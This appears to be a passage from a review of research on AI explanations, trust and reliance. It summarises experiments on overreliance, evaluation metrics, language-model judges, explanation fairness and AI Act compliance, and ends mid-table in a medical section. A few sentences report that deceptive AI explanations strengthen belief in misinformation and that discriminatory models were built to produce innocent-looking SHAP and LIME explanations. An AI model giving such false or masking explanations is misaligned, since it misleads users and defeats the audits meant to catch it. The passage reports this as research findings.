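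Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do, but some confuse the two. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments meant to measure trust. In the first, people followed the machine's prediction more often when they were given explanations. In the second, explanations made no difference to people's answers on a questionnaire. These results don't conflict, because the first experiment measured reliance and only the second measured trust. In a third study they cite, people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

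### The argument that explanations build trust

The common argument for explanations has three premises:

1. Explanations increase people's trust in an agent.
2. People who trust an agent more rely on it more.
3. Relying on it more leads to better decisions.

There is moderate support for the idea that people trust AI more when it explains itself. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Individual studies vary. For example, CEMA's explanations of driving decisions were associated with only slightly higher trust in self-driving cars. Visser (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, calls the evidence mixed or inconclusive.

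The second premise tends to be true, but not always. Scharowski and colleagues point out that workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect whether people rely on a system.

The third premise can fail even if the other two hold. In this invented example, an agent gives a yes-or-no recommendation on 100 loan applications and is right about 80 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
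|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| Total accepted | 68 | 88 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 12 | 2 |
| Correct final decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 70 + 2 = 72 |

When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation produces the right decision. The explanations led the loan officer to accept 20 more recommendations, but 10 of those were wrong, so the number of correct decisions stayed the same. Underreliance, the share of right recommendations that the officer rejected, fell from 25% to 12.5%. Overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations that the officer accepted, rose from 40% to 90%. A bank that tracked only the acceptance rate would wrongly conclude that the explanations had improved the officer's decisions.

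If the officer had accepted every recommendation, 80 decisions would have been correct. An explanation can therefore improve results just by making people defer to a more accurate agent, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) present the largest recent summary of experiments on people working with AI in *AutoAnalysis*. Their system uses AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI and extract the results. By October 2026 it had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. An effect size here is the difference between two groups' average performance, divided by the typical spread of individual results.

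People working with AI did 0.53 better than people working alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did 0.35 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. People gained more from working with an AI when it gave explanations (p = 0.002).

That last result is encouraging, but Vaccaro and colleagues describe it as exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. They also report the result only for gains over people working alone, which people can achieve by deferring to a stronger AI.

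The same researchers' earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.23. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more.

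Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

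### Experiments with language-model explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment in which 125 high-school graduates judged answers they couldn't easily check. Each participant saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by the language model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

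The researchers split participants into five equal groups. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. The figures for wrong answers below follow from the other two columns:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
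|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less clear-cut, because people who saw the chain of thought accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and judged as accurately as people who saw both sides. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of five or six percentage points could be due to chance.

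The researchers also measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It ranged from 41% when people saw arguments on both sides to 47% when they saw only the answer. These rates are high because half of the answers were wrong. If the model had been right 95% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would have been about 4% in both groups.

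*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) examines people who knew something the AI didn't. Its 752 participants acted as hiring managers and received recommendations from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second half of the experiment, they could also see how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, which affected the correct decision more than education or experience did. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this information.

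In this half, participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version of its reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw a long version. Knowing about personality improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version, and 15.0 with the long one. A loan officer who knows that an applicant is about to start a better-paid job could likewise give that knowledge too little weight after reading the agent's reasons.

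The effect is small, but it appeared even though participants had recorded their own decision before seeing the AI's and had a financial incentive to be accurate. Shortening the reasoning did little to reduce the effect.

### Two earlier experiments on accepting advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, observed that explanations had seemed to help mostly in studies where the AI was much more accurate than people, so they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed the experiment in each condition. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

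People working alone judged beer reviews correctly 82% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, much as in the invented loan example.

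Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explaining its choice improved accuracy, but most people could spot those mistakes without help. Explaining both possible answers did no better overall than explaining one, so giving arguments for both is not proven to reduce overreliance.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others went through what the researchers call cognitive forcing, in which they had to ask for the suggestion and explanation, wait 30 seconds for them or make their own choice first.

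| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse than people without AI on meals where the AI was wrong. It also made no significant difference to accuracy across all meals. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is further evidence against treating trust as the goal. Participants overall gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a bank that chose its software by staff satisfaction might reject the safer version.

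### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes too much effort. A simple version of their argument is that checking is worthwhile if

cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × cost of a mistake

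An explanation helps if it makes checking an agent's decision much faster than deciding alone. If a lending agent is wrong 20% of the time and the loan officer loses an hour of work to each mistake, it is worth spending up to 12 minutes per application on a check that would catch any mistake. Comparing one figure with a payslip takes a minute, but reassessing the whole application might take two hours.

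They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route. On the largest mazes, the highlighted route reduced overreliance. On small and medium mazes, it made no clear difference, presumably because people could easily find the exit themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help even on the largest mazes, because following them was too much work. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

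In the clearest design, the route turned blue after it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But in these studies, the AI's route always crossed a wall when its answer was wrong, so anyone who checked carefully would find the mistake. If a lending agent misreads an applicant's salary and refuses a loan, its letter may give low income as the reason and contain no sign of the mistake. To make the mistake easy to find, the letter would have to state the salary the agent used and show the part of the payslip it came from.

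Fok (2023) argues in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. For example, a loan officer can check an applicant's income against a payslip, but can't check today whether the applicant will repay over the next five years.

Fok also distinguishes two ways of judging whether reliance is appropriate. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right, while strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if following the advice was a sensible policy given what the person knew. An officer who knows that the agent is right 80% of the time and that their own judgment is right 70% of the time may sensibly accept a recommendation they can't check, even if it later proves wrong.

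A newer experiment with LSAT questions fits the idea that verification matters, because such questions contain most of what people need to check an answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations by a language model helped people both to accept right answers and to recover from wrong ones:

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
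|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Judging by these figures, the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people who saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. This is the strongest counterexample to the view that explanations only make people more compliant. But these people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

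Showing uncertainty can also help. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews experiments in which statements of uncertainty reduced overreliance on language models, and in which people took contradictions within an answer as a sign that it might be wrong. But marking individual words as uncertain often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them rely on the model appropriately. Stated confidence is useful only if it tracks how often the system is right. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their review model's confidence scores before showing them to anyone, because the raw scores didn't reflect its accuracy well.

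Links to sources make checking easier, and *PaperTrail* reports that verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the claim. A loan officer who sees a link to an applicant's payslip may become more confident without opening it.

### Relying on an agent that has already acted

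In over 95% of the systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. People rely on an autonomous agent differently. Its user lets it run, and an applicant it refuses accepts the refusal instead of contesting it. The experiments above don't measure this kind of reliance. If explanations made applicants less likely to contest both correct and mistaken refusals, the bank would receive fewer complaints and correct fewer of its mistakes.

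Someone who oversees several agents can't study each one's reasons in real time. *Mediating Explainer for Human Autonomy Teaming* (Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton, 2024) proposes a separate AI system that collects the agents' explanations and adapts them for each audience. People would then trust the operation as a whole instead of individual agents. The proposal is purely conceptual, and Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton acknowledge that people would also need grounds to trust the intermediary. Trusting the whole operation could also keep people from noticing that a single agent is unreliable, such as the one that reads payslips in a lending operation.

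Sometimes another AI reads the explanation. In one experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two older language models judged whether a system's predictions were reliable. On familiar data, a written explanation raised their accuracy from 95% to 98%. On data unlike what the system had learned from, when they should have doubted its predictions, an explanation lowered their accuracy from 30% to 15%. A bank that has a second model review its lending agent's reasons could therefore catch fewer mistakes.

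### Explanations that persuade without informing

People sometimes respond to the presence of a reason more than to its content. In a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. The empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was larger. This suggests that people consider a request more carefully when agreeing is more inconvenient.

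False explanations can be more harmful than empty ones. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that false explanations can strengthen people's belief in misinformation. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw one answer at a time rated answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones.

Cruder forms of persuasion may work less well. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested the effect of adding urgency, appeals to authority and claims about what other people do to AI-written paragraphs. Average trust was 3.90 with these additions and 3.97 without them. The participants were highly educated and used to technology, and may have recognised the additions as sales language, a warning sign that is missing when a false reason sounds ordinary.

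### Trust after an error

People can also trust an agent too little, especially after seeing it fail. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) describes research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was more accurate than the human alternative. Explaining the mistake may persuade them to use the algorithm again.

Most of the evidence on how explanations restore trust after a failure comes from studies of robots. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), specific explanations of a failure restore trust better than general acknowledgements, and combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective approaches. People also trust a robot more if it tries to repair the damage, even imperfectly, than if it does nothing. Promises to do better can backfire if the robot fails again. However, *AI Apology* (2024) cites a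 study in which an explanation restored less trust than a statement that the system would change.

Restoring trust is desirable only if the agent deserves it. Suppose a lending agent misreads a salary because the applicant's photo of a payslip cut off the word "monthly". An apology might persuade the loan officer to trust the agent as before, even though the agent would make the same mistake with the next cropped photo. An explanation of the cause would let the officer check photographed payslips and leave the others to the agent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) traces this idea to Lee and See, who use the term "resolution" for how closely differences in a person's trust follow differences in what the automation can do. The officer should still look at the photo, because a language model could have made up the explanation about the missing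 word.

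## How the quality of an explanation is measured

A bank can judge its lending agent's refusal letters by asking applicants how satisfied they are, testing what they understood, asking them to predict the agent's next decision, or checking whether they get better at something they need to do, such as spotting a mistake in their file. These measures often give conflicting results. Some researchers now use language models in place of human readers, which saves money but adds another source of error.

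### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use:

- **Application-grounded:** the intended users do the real task. Loan officers review applications with the agent's explanations, and researchers count the mistakes they catch.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task. Members of the public read an explanation and predict what the agent would decide about an invented applicant.
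- **Functionally grounded:** nobody reads anything. A program might count the facts in each explanation, on the assumption that shorter explanations are easier to follow.

The first level gives the strongest evidence but takes up experts' time. The third takes little effort, but counting the facts in an explanation is informative only if experiments with people have already shown that the count tracks understanding. For application-grounded tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by people help other people.

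### Satisfaction scales

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as the degree to which people feel they understand the system. Their scale has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Three of them, adapted to the lending agent, are:

- "From the explanation, I understand how the agent works."
- "This explanation of how the agent works has sufficient detail."
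- "This explanation of how the agent works is useful to my goals."

A separate "goodness checklist" covers similar qualities, but independent researchers fill it in by looking only at the explanation. A letter could pass the checklist for clarity and still leave an applicant dissatisfied because it did not address their question. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend a trust questionnaire, with statements such as "I am wary of the tool". It is meant for people with long experience of the system, so it would not suit an applicant who has read one letter.

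There is little evidence that the satisfaction scale works. People's answers to its statements were consistent with one another. Eight volunteers then used it to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones scored higher, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors, so the test did not show whether the scale can distinguish a true explanation from a fluent false one.

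### Tests of understanding

People can feel they understand a system and be wrong, so Hoffman and colleagues measure a person's actual understanding of it, or mental model, separately from their satisfaction with the explanation. One way to measure understanding is to have people predict results for new cases. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment in which people did this after learning about blood alcohol content with different kinds of explanation. Those who had studied counterfactual explanations were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group. The gaps are small, and the experiment tested people's understanding of blood alcohol content, whereas a refused applicant needs to understand how the agent decides.

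### Simulatability tests

Simulatability is how well a person who has read an explanation can predict what the agent will do in another case. A test for the lending agent could work like this:

1. Researchers take a decision the agent has made, such as refusing an applicant whose debts are 45% of their income, together with its explanation.
2. They change the application, for example by lowering the debts to 38%, and run the agent again without showing anyone the result.
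3. They randomly divide participants into two groups. Both see the original application, the original decision and the changed application, but only one group sees the explanation.
4. Everyone predicts the agent's decision on the changed application.
5. The researchers repeat this with many applications and compare the groups.

If A is the share of correct predictions, the gain from the explanation is

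G = A(with explanation) − A(without explanation)

If people with the letter are right 74% of the time and people without it 62%, the gain is 12 percentage points. The group without the letter is needed because people can guess many decisions from the application alone. The scaled formula from the study of 18 language models described earlier would give 32%.

Some researchers test the same group twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor answers first without the explanation and then with it. This requires fewer participants than comparing two groups, but people may improve on the second attempt just because they have had longer to think.

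Results vary with the task and the reader. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that language models' explanations helped people predict how the models would summarise news, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studies explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes, with five language models as the readers. The original explanations didn't help these readers. After the tested models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

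### Measures for agents that learn

Predicting the next decision suits a lending agent, but a self-driving car makes thousands of small decisions on one journey. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose measuring what explanations enable people to do at several time scales. The examples here apply their measures to the car:

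| What people do | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will the car brake or change lanes? | People may guess it, and it reveals little about a long journey |
| Identify the overall goal | Did engineers train it to save time or fuel? | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Identify the next sub-goal | Is it heading for the exit or just passing the lorry? | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
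| Find what would change the action | Would it stay in lane behind a faster lorry? | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |
| Complete a task with the agent | Does a safety driver take over when necessary? | The team may succeed without the explanation |
| Avoid conflicts with the agent | Do the driver and car try to steer in different directions? | Conflicts are hard to measure |

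Researchers can also record how long people take, though this measure is noisy. The choice of test limits which explanations researchers can compare, because a test is pointless if the explanation states the answer. Counterfactual explanations, for example, describe what would change the action, so researchers can't fairly include them in a test that asks people this. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition without explanations in every study. Their paper proposes these measures but does not test them.

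### Why satisfaction and prediction can disagree

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the second measure in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants tried to identify the agent's goal from four kinds of explanation, then rated each kind from 1 to 5.

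| Explanation | Goals identified | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the agent almost as well from the sentence as from the video, yet with the sentence they did little better than guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time. When they felt very confident about an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although these produced the second-best accuracy.

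A sentence such as "the agent moves left" is easy to read but could describe an agent with any of the four goals, and people may mistake understanding the sentence for understanding the agent. The expected rewards were harder to read but contained a useful clue, because they were negative only for the agent whose goal was to lose a life. On the other three goals, people who saw the expected rewards did about as well as chance. A refusal letter that blames an applicant's "overall financial profile" could likewise be easy to read without helping anyone predict a decision.

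The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much any explanation helped. It is still strong evidence against judging explanations by ratings alone. Ratings are useful for learning which explanations people would choose to read. Comparing people's confidence with their accuracy can reveal explanations that mislead.

### Success at the real task

An explanation can improve predictions without helping anyone do what they came to do. For a loan officer, success means accepting the agent's right recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. For an applicant seeking recourse, Kenny and colleagues propose

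value = average of (follows the advice × benefit from following it)

where the first term is 1 if the person acts on the advice and 0 if not. Suppose 20% of applicants follow advice to cut their debts by €4,000 and each gains €500 from the resulting loan. The value is €100 per applicant. If 50% follow advice to find a guarantor and each gains €300, the value is €150, so the second piece of advice is better even though each person who follows it gains less. A program that only looked for the smallest change to an application would miss this.

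### Language models as judges

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Kenny and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the participants. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier experiments and compared how the models and the people ranked the explanations. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation was highest for persuading people to watch a film (0.76) and lowest for recourse (0.51) and helping people improve a model (0.57).

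The models made some serious errors that don't show up in these averages. Three of the experiments compared only three conditions, so a correlation of 0.5 means the model swapped two neighbours in the ranking. On the model-improvement task, Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored −0.5, which means they put none of the three explanations in the right place. A developer who relied on either model would have chosen the wrong explanation.

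Kenny and colleagues explain when a ranking should survive a model's errors. If μ is the average human score for an explanation and ε is the model's error, the model gives it μ + ε. The model is sure to rank explanations 1 and 2 correctly if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

Suppose people rate two letters 5.0 and 4.6. A model that overrates them by 1.1 and 1.2 gives 6.1 and 5.8, which preserves the order. If it overrates the second by 1.7 instead, that letter gets 6.3 and wrongly ranks first. Model judges are therefore most reliable when the difference between the letters' ratings is large, but in those cases a small experiment with people would also be enough. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) similarly reports that models can recover the direction of an effect but not necessarily its size.

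Models can also rate explanations directly. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 score explanations on eight qualities and found a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. But GPT-5.4's faithfulness scores had almost no relation (−0.13) to the results of a standard faithfulness test, which removes the inputs that an explanation calls important and measures how much the output changes. The method that produced an explanation accounted for about 87% of the variation in these scores. Since the prompt named the method, GPT-5.4 may have judged SHAP explanations by the method's reputation.

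A model judge that agrees with people about one quality of an explanation may not agree with them about it in another task. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), on image classification, the judge matched people especially well on conciseness. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), on software failures, judges matched people on causes and suggested fixes but less well on brevity, and people also disagreed with each other about brevity. For recommender systems, such as those that suggest films, *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports the largest gap between models and people on scrutability, which is whether users can tell the system it has made a mistake. Both people and models gave longer explanations higher ratings.

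Using several models as judges doesn't ensure that their scores match human judgments. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), two model judges agreed closely about trustworthiness, but a third judge's scores correlated with neither's, and no judge's scores correlated significantly with those of human participants. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found only fair agreement between models and a legal expert, but its sample of 30 documents was too small to be reliable.

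*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking models against human answers for every new use. A bank could reasonably use a model to discard poor drafts of a letter, but not to decide whether applicants understand the final version. The same caution applies to the evaluation of AXIS, the traffic explanation method described earlier.

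### Whether explanations serve every group equally

A bank's decisions can be fair while its explanations are not. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the example of two loan applicants who are identical except that they belong to different social groups. The model approves both, but the explanation for one counts debt more heavily against them, while the other gets more credit for income. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this. Popoola and Sheppard propose the condition

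P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = b)

Here E(X) is the explanation, S is any set of possible explanations, X_rel is the facts relevant to the decision, and a and b are two groups. People with the same relevant facts should have the same chance of getting any particular explanation, whichever group they belong to. This depends on which facts someone decides are relevant. If a bank counts postcode as relevant, groups that live in different areas can get different explanations without breaking the condition.

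The same explanation may not help everyone equally. Popoola and Sheppard call the equal ability of all groups to understand and act on explanations "epistemic fairness", and write that no existing metric measures it. A simulatability test could measure part of it by calculating the gain separately for each group. If a letter improved native speakers' predictions by 14 percentage points and other applicants' by only 4, the bank would know the letter needed rewriting. The test would not show whether both groups could act on what they had learned.

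Popoola and Sheppard also argue that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model treats groups fairly. Researchers have built discriminatory models for which SHAP and LIME produced innocent-looking explanations. Even without deliberate deception, establishing from observational data that a model's reasoning is fair requires assumptions about cause and effect. A bank therefore has to test the model for discrimination directly.

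### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, 2026) assessed how well ten common explanation methods fit the EU's AI Act. They first translated its articles into technical properties. For Article 86, the right to an explanation, these are faithfulness, simplicity and robustness, which means that similar cases get similar explanations and that the explanations are hard to manipulate.

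They then scored each method from 1 to 5 on detailed versions of these properties. ChatGPT drafted the scores from the literature, and the researchers revised every one. Each score s, divided by 5, receives a weight λ of 1 if they judged the property mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partly required. The score for a category such as robustness is

Σ λs / Σ λ

and the final score is the average of the categories. Methods that explain the wrong thing, such as overall behaviour when the law asks about one decision, drop out beforehand.

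For SHAP under Article 86, robustness consists of stability, which is mandatory, and resistance to manipulation, which is partly required. SHAP scores 4 out of 5 on both, so its robustness is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8. The same calculation gives these results, including for two methods outside the published top three:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Article 86 score |
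|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactual search) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for the information and oversight duties in Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for technical documentation under Article 11 (0.76). Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings. However, Sovrano and colleagues did not vary the methods' scores, which rest on expert opinion. They also warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

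The assessment is functionally grounded, since no applicant read any of the explanations. Article 86 requires explanations to be clear and meaningful, and a list of Shapley values may be neither. The EU's highest court has suggested that a counterfactual might satisfy the GDPR, although counterfactual search ranks well below SHAP in this assessment. The scores also don't reflect how hard it is to use these methods on agents that work in several steps.

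### A plan for testing the lending agent

Suppose a bank wants to replace its standard refusal letter, which gives one general reason. The new letter states the income and debts the agent used, the limit it applied and the line of the payslip it read. The bank could test the letter on applicants, and the same information on loan officers:

| | Applicants | Loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 400 people who have recently applied for a loan, half of them not native speakers of the letter's language | 60 officers, who each review 40 past applications, including 10 that the agent got wrong |
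| Comparison | A random half of each language group gets the new letter and the rest get the standard one | Each officer reviews 20 applications with the new information and 20 without, in random order, with 5 mistakes in each set |
| Main measure | Correct predictions of the agent's decisions on 8 changed applications | Share of the agent's mistakes that officers correct |
| Other measures | Requests for review of 2 faulty and 2 correct refusals, using payslips that participants treat as their own; satisfaction | Right recommendations accepted, overall accuracy, time per application, satisfaction |
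| Failure | A gain of less than 5 percentage points, or no increase in requests to review the faulty refusals | An improvement of less than 10 percentage points, or lower overall accuracy than the agent alone (75%) |

Independent reviewers would first use the original documents to determine the correct decision on each past application. The agent is probably wrong more often in the test than in ordinary work, so officers may be more suspicious than usual.

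If applicants' individual prediction scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the gain is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2 points. The 95% margin of error is about 4 points, so a gain of 5 points would be hard to attribute to chance. The margin of error for the difference in gains between native speakers and others is about 8 points, so the test would reliably detect only a large gap. Halving that margin would require about 1,600 people.

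The criteria for failure do not include applicants' satisfaction. If applicants liked the new letter more but predicted the agent's decisions no better, the bank should not adopt it, because it would only make them feel better informed.

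## Explanations for clinicians and patients

When an AI agent recommends a treatment, a clinician has to decide, often within minutes, whether to accept or override the recommendation. The patient then has to decide whether to consent. Suppose an agent reads the records of a 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and recommends a blood thinner. Her doctor needs to know which guideline and test results the agent used, and whether it took into account her stomach bleed last year. The patient needs to know how much the drug would lower her risk of a stroke, how much it would raise her risk of bleeding, and what other options she has.

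Doctors need an explanation they can check against the records. Patients mainly need a justification of the treatment, which their doctor can often give without knowing how the agent works.

### Which explanations suit whom

Developers of medical AI mostly offer four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | What a clinician can do with it | What a patient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence and guidelines | Check the recommendation against a source they already trust | See that the treatment is standard, if someone puts the source into plain words |
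| Similar past cases | Look for a difference that matters, such as a previous bleed | Learn what happened to people like her |
| Stated uncertainty | Decide whether to order another test or ask a colleague | Weigh the risks, if the figure describes outcomes and not just the model's confidence |
| Heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the output | Check whether the model used a relevant part of the image | Very little, because it doesn't cover risks or alternatives |

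Patients seem to want reasons most when something goes wrong. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI diagnostic systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which 80 students played patients whom a simulated AI wrongly diagnosed with irritable bowel syndrome. Their symptoms returned, and the AI eventually changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease. Explanations made participants more satisfied while the diagnosis was in doubt, but had little effect before or after. The experiment did not test whether explanations helped participants make better decisions about treatment.

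Information about accuracy also matters to patients. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, collected 2,675 responses from people choosing between a human doctor and an AI in hypothetical cases. People were more likely to choose the AI if their own doctor told them it had proved more accurate.

### Heat maps and biased AI

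In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI is wrong. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

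Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations of the predictions.

| AI help | Diagnostic accuracy | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
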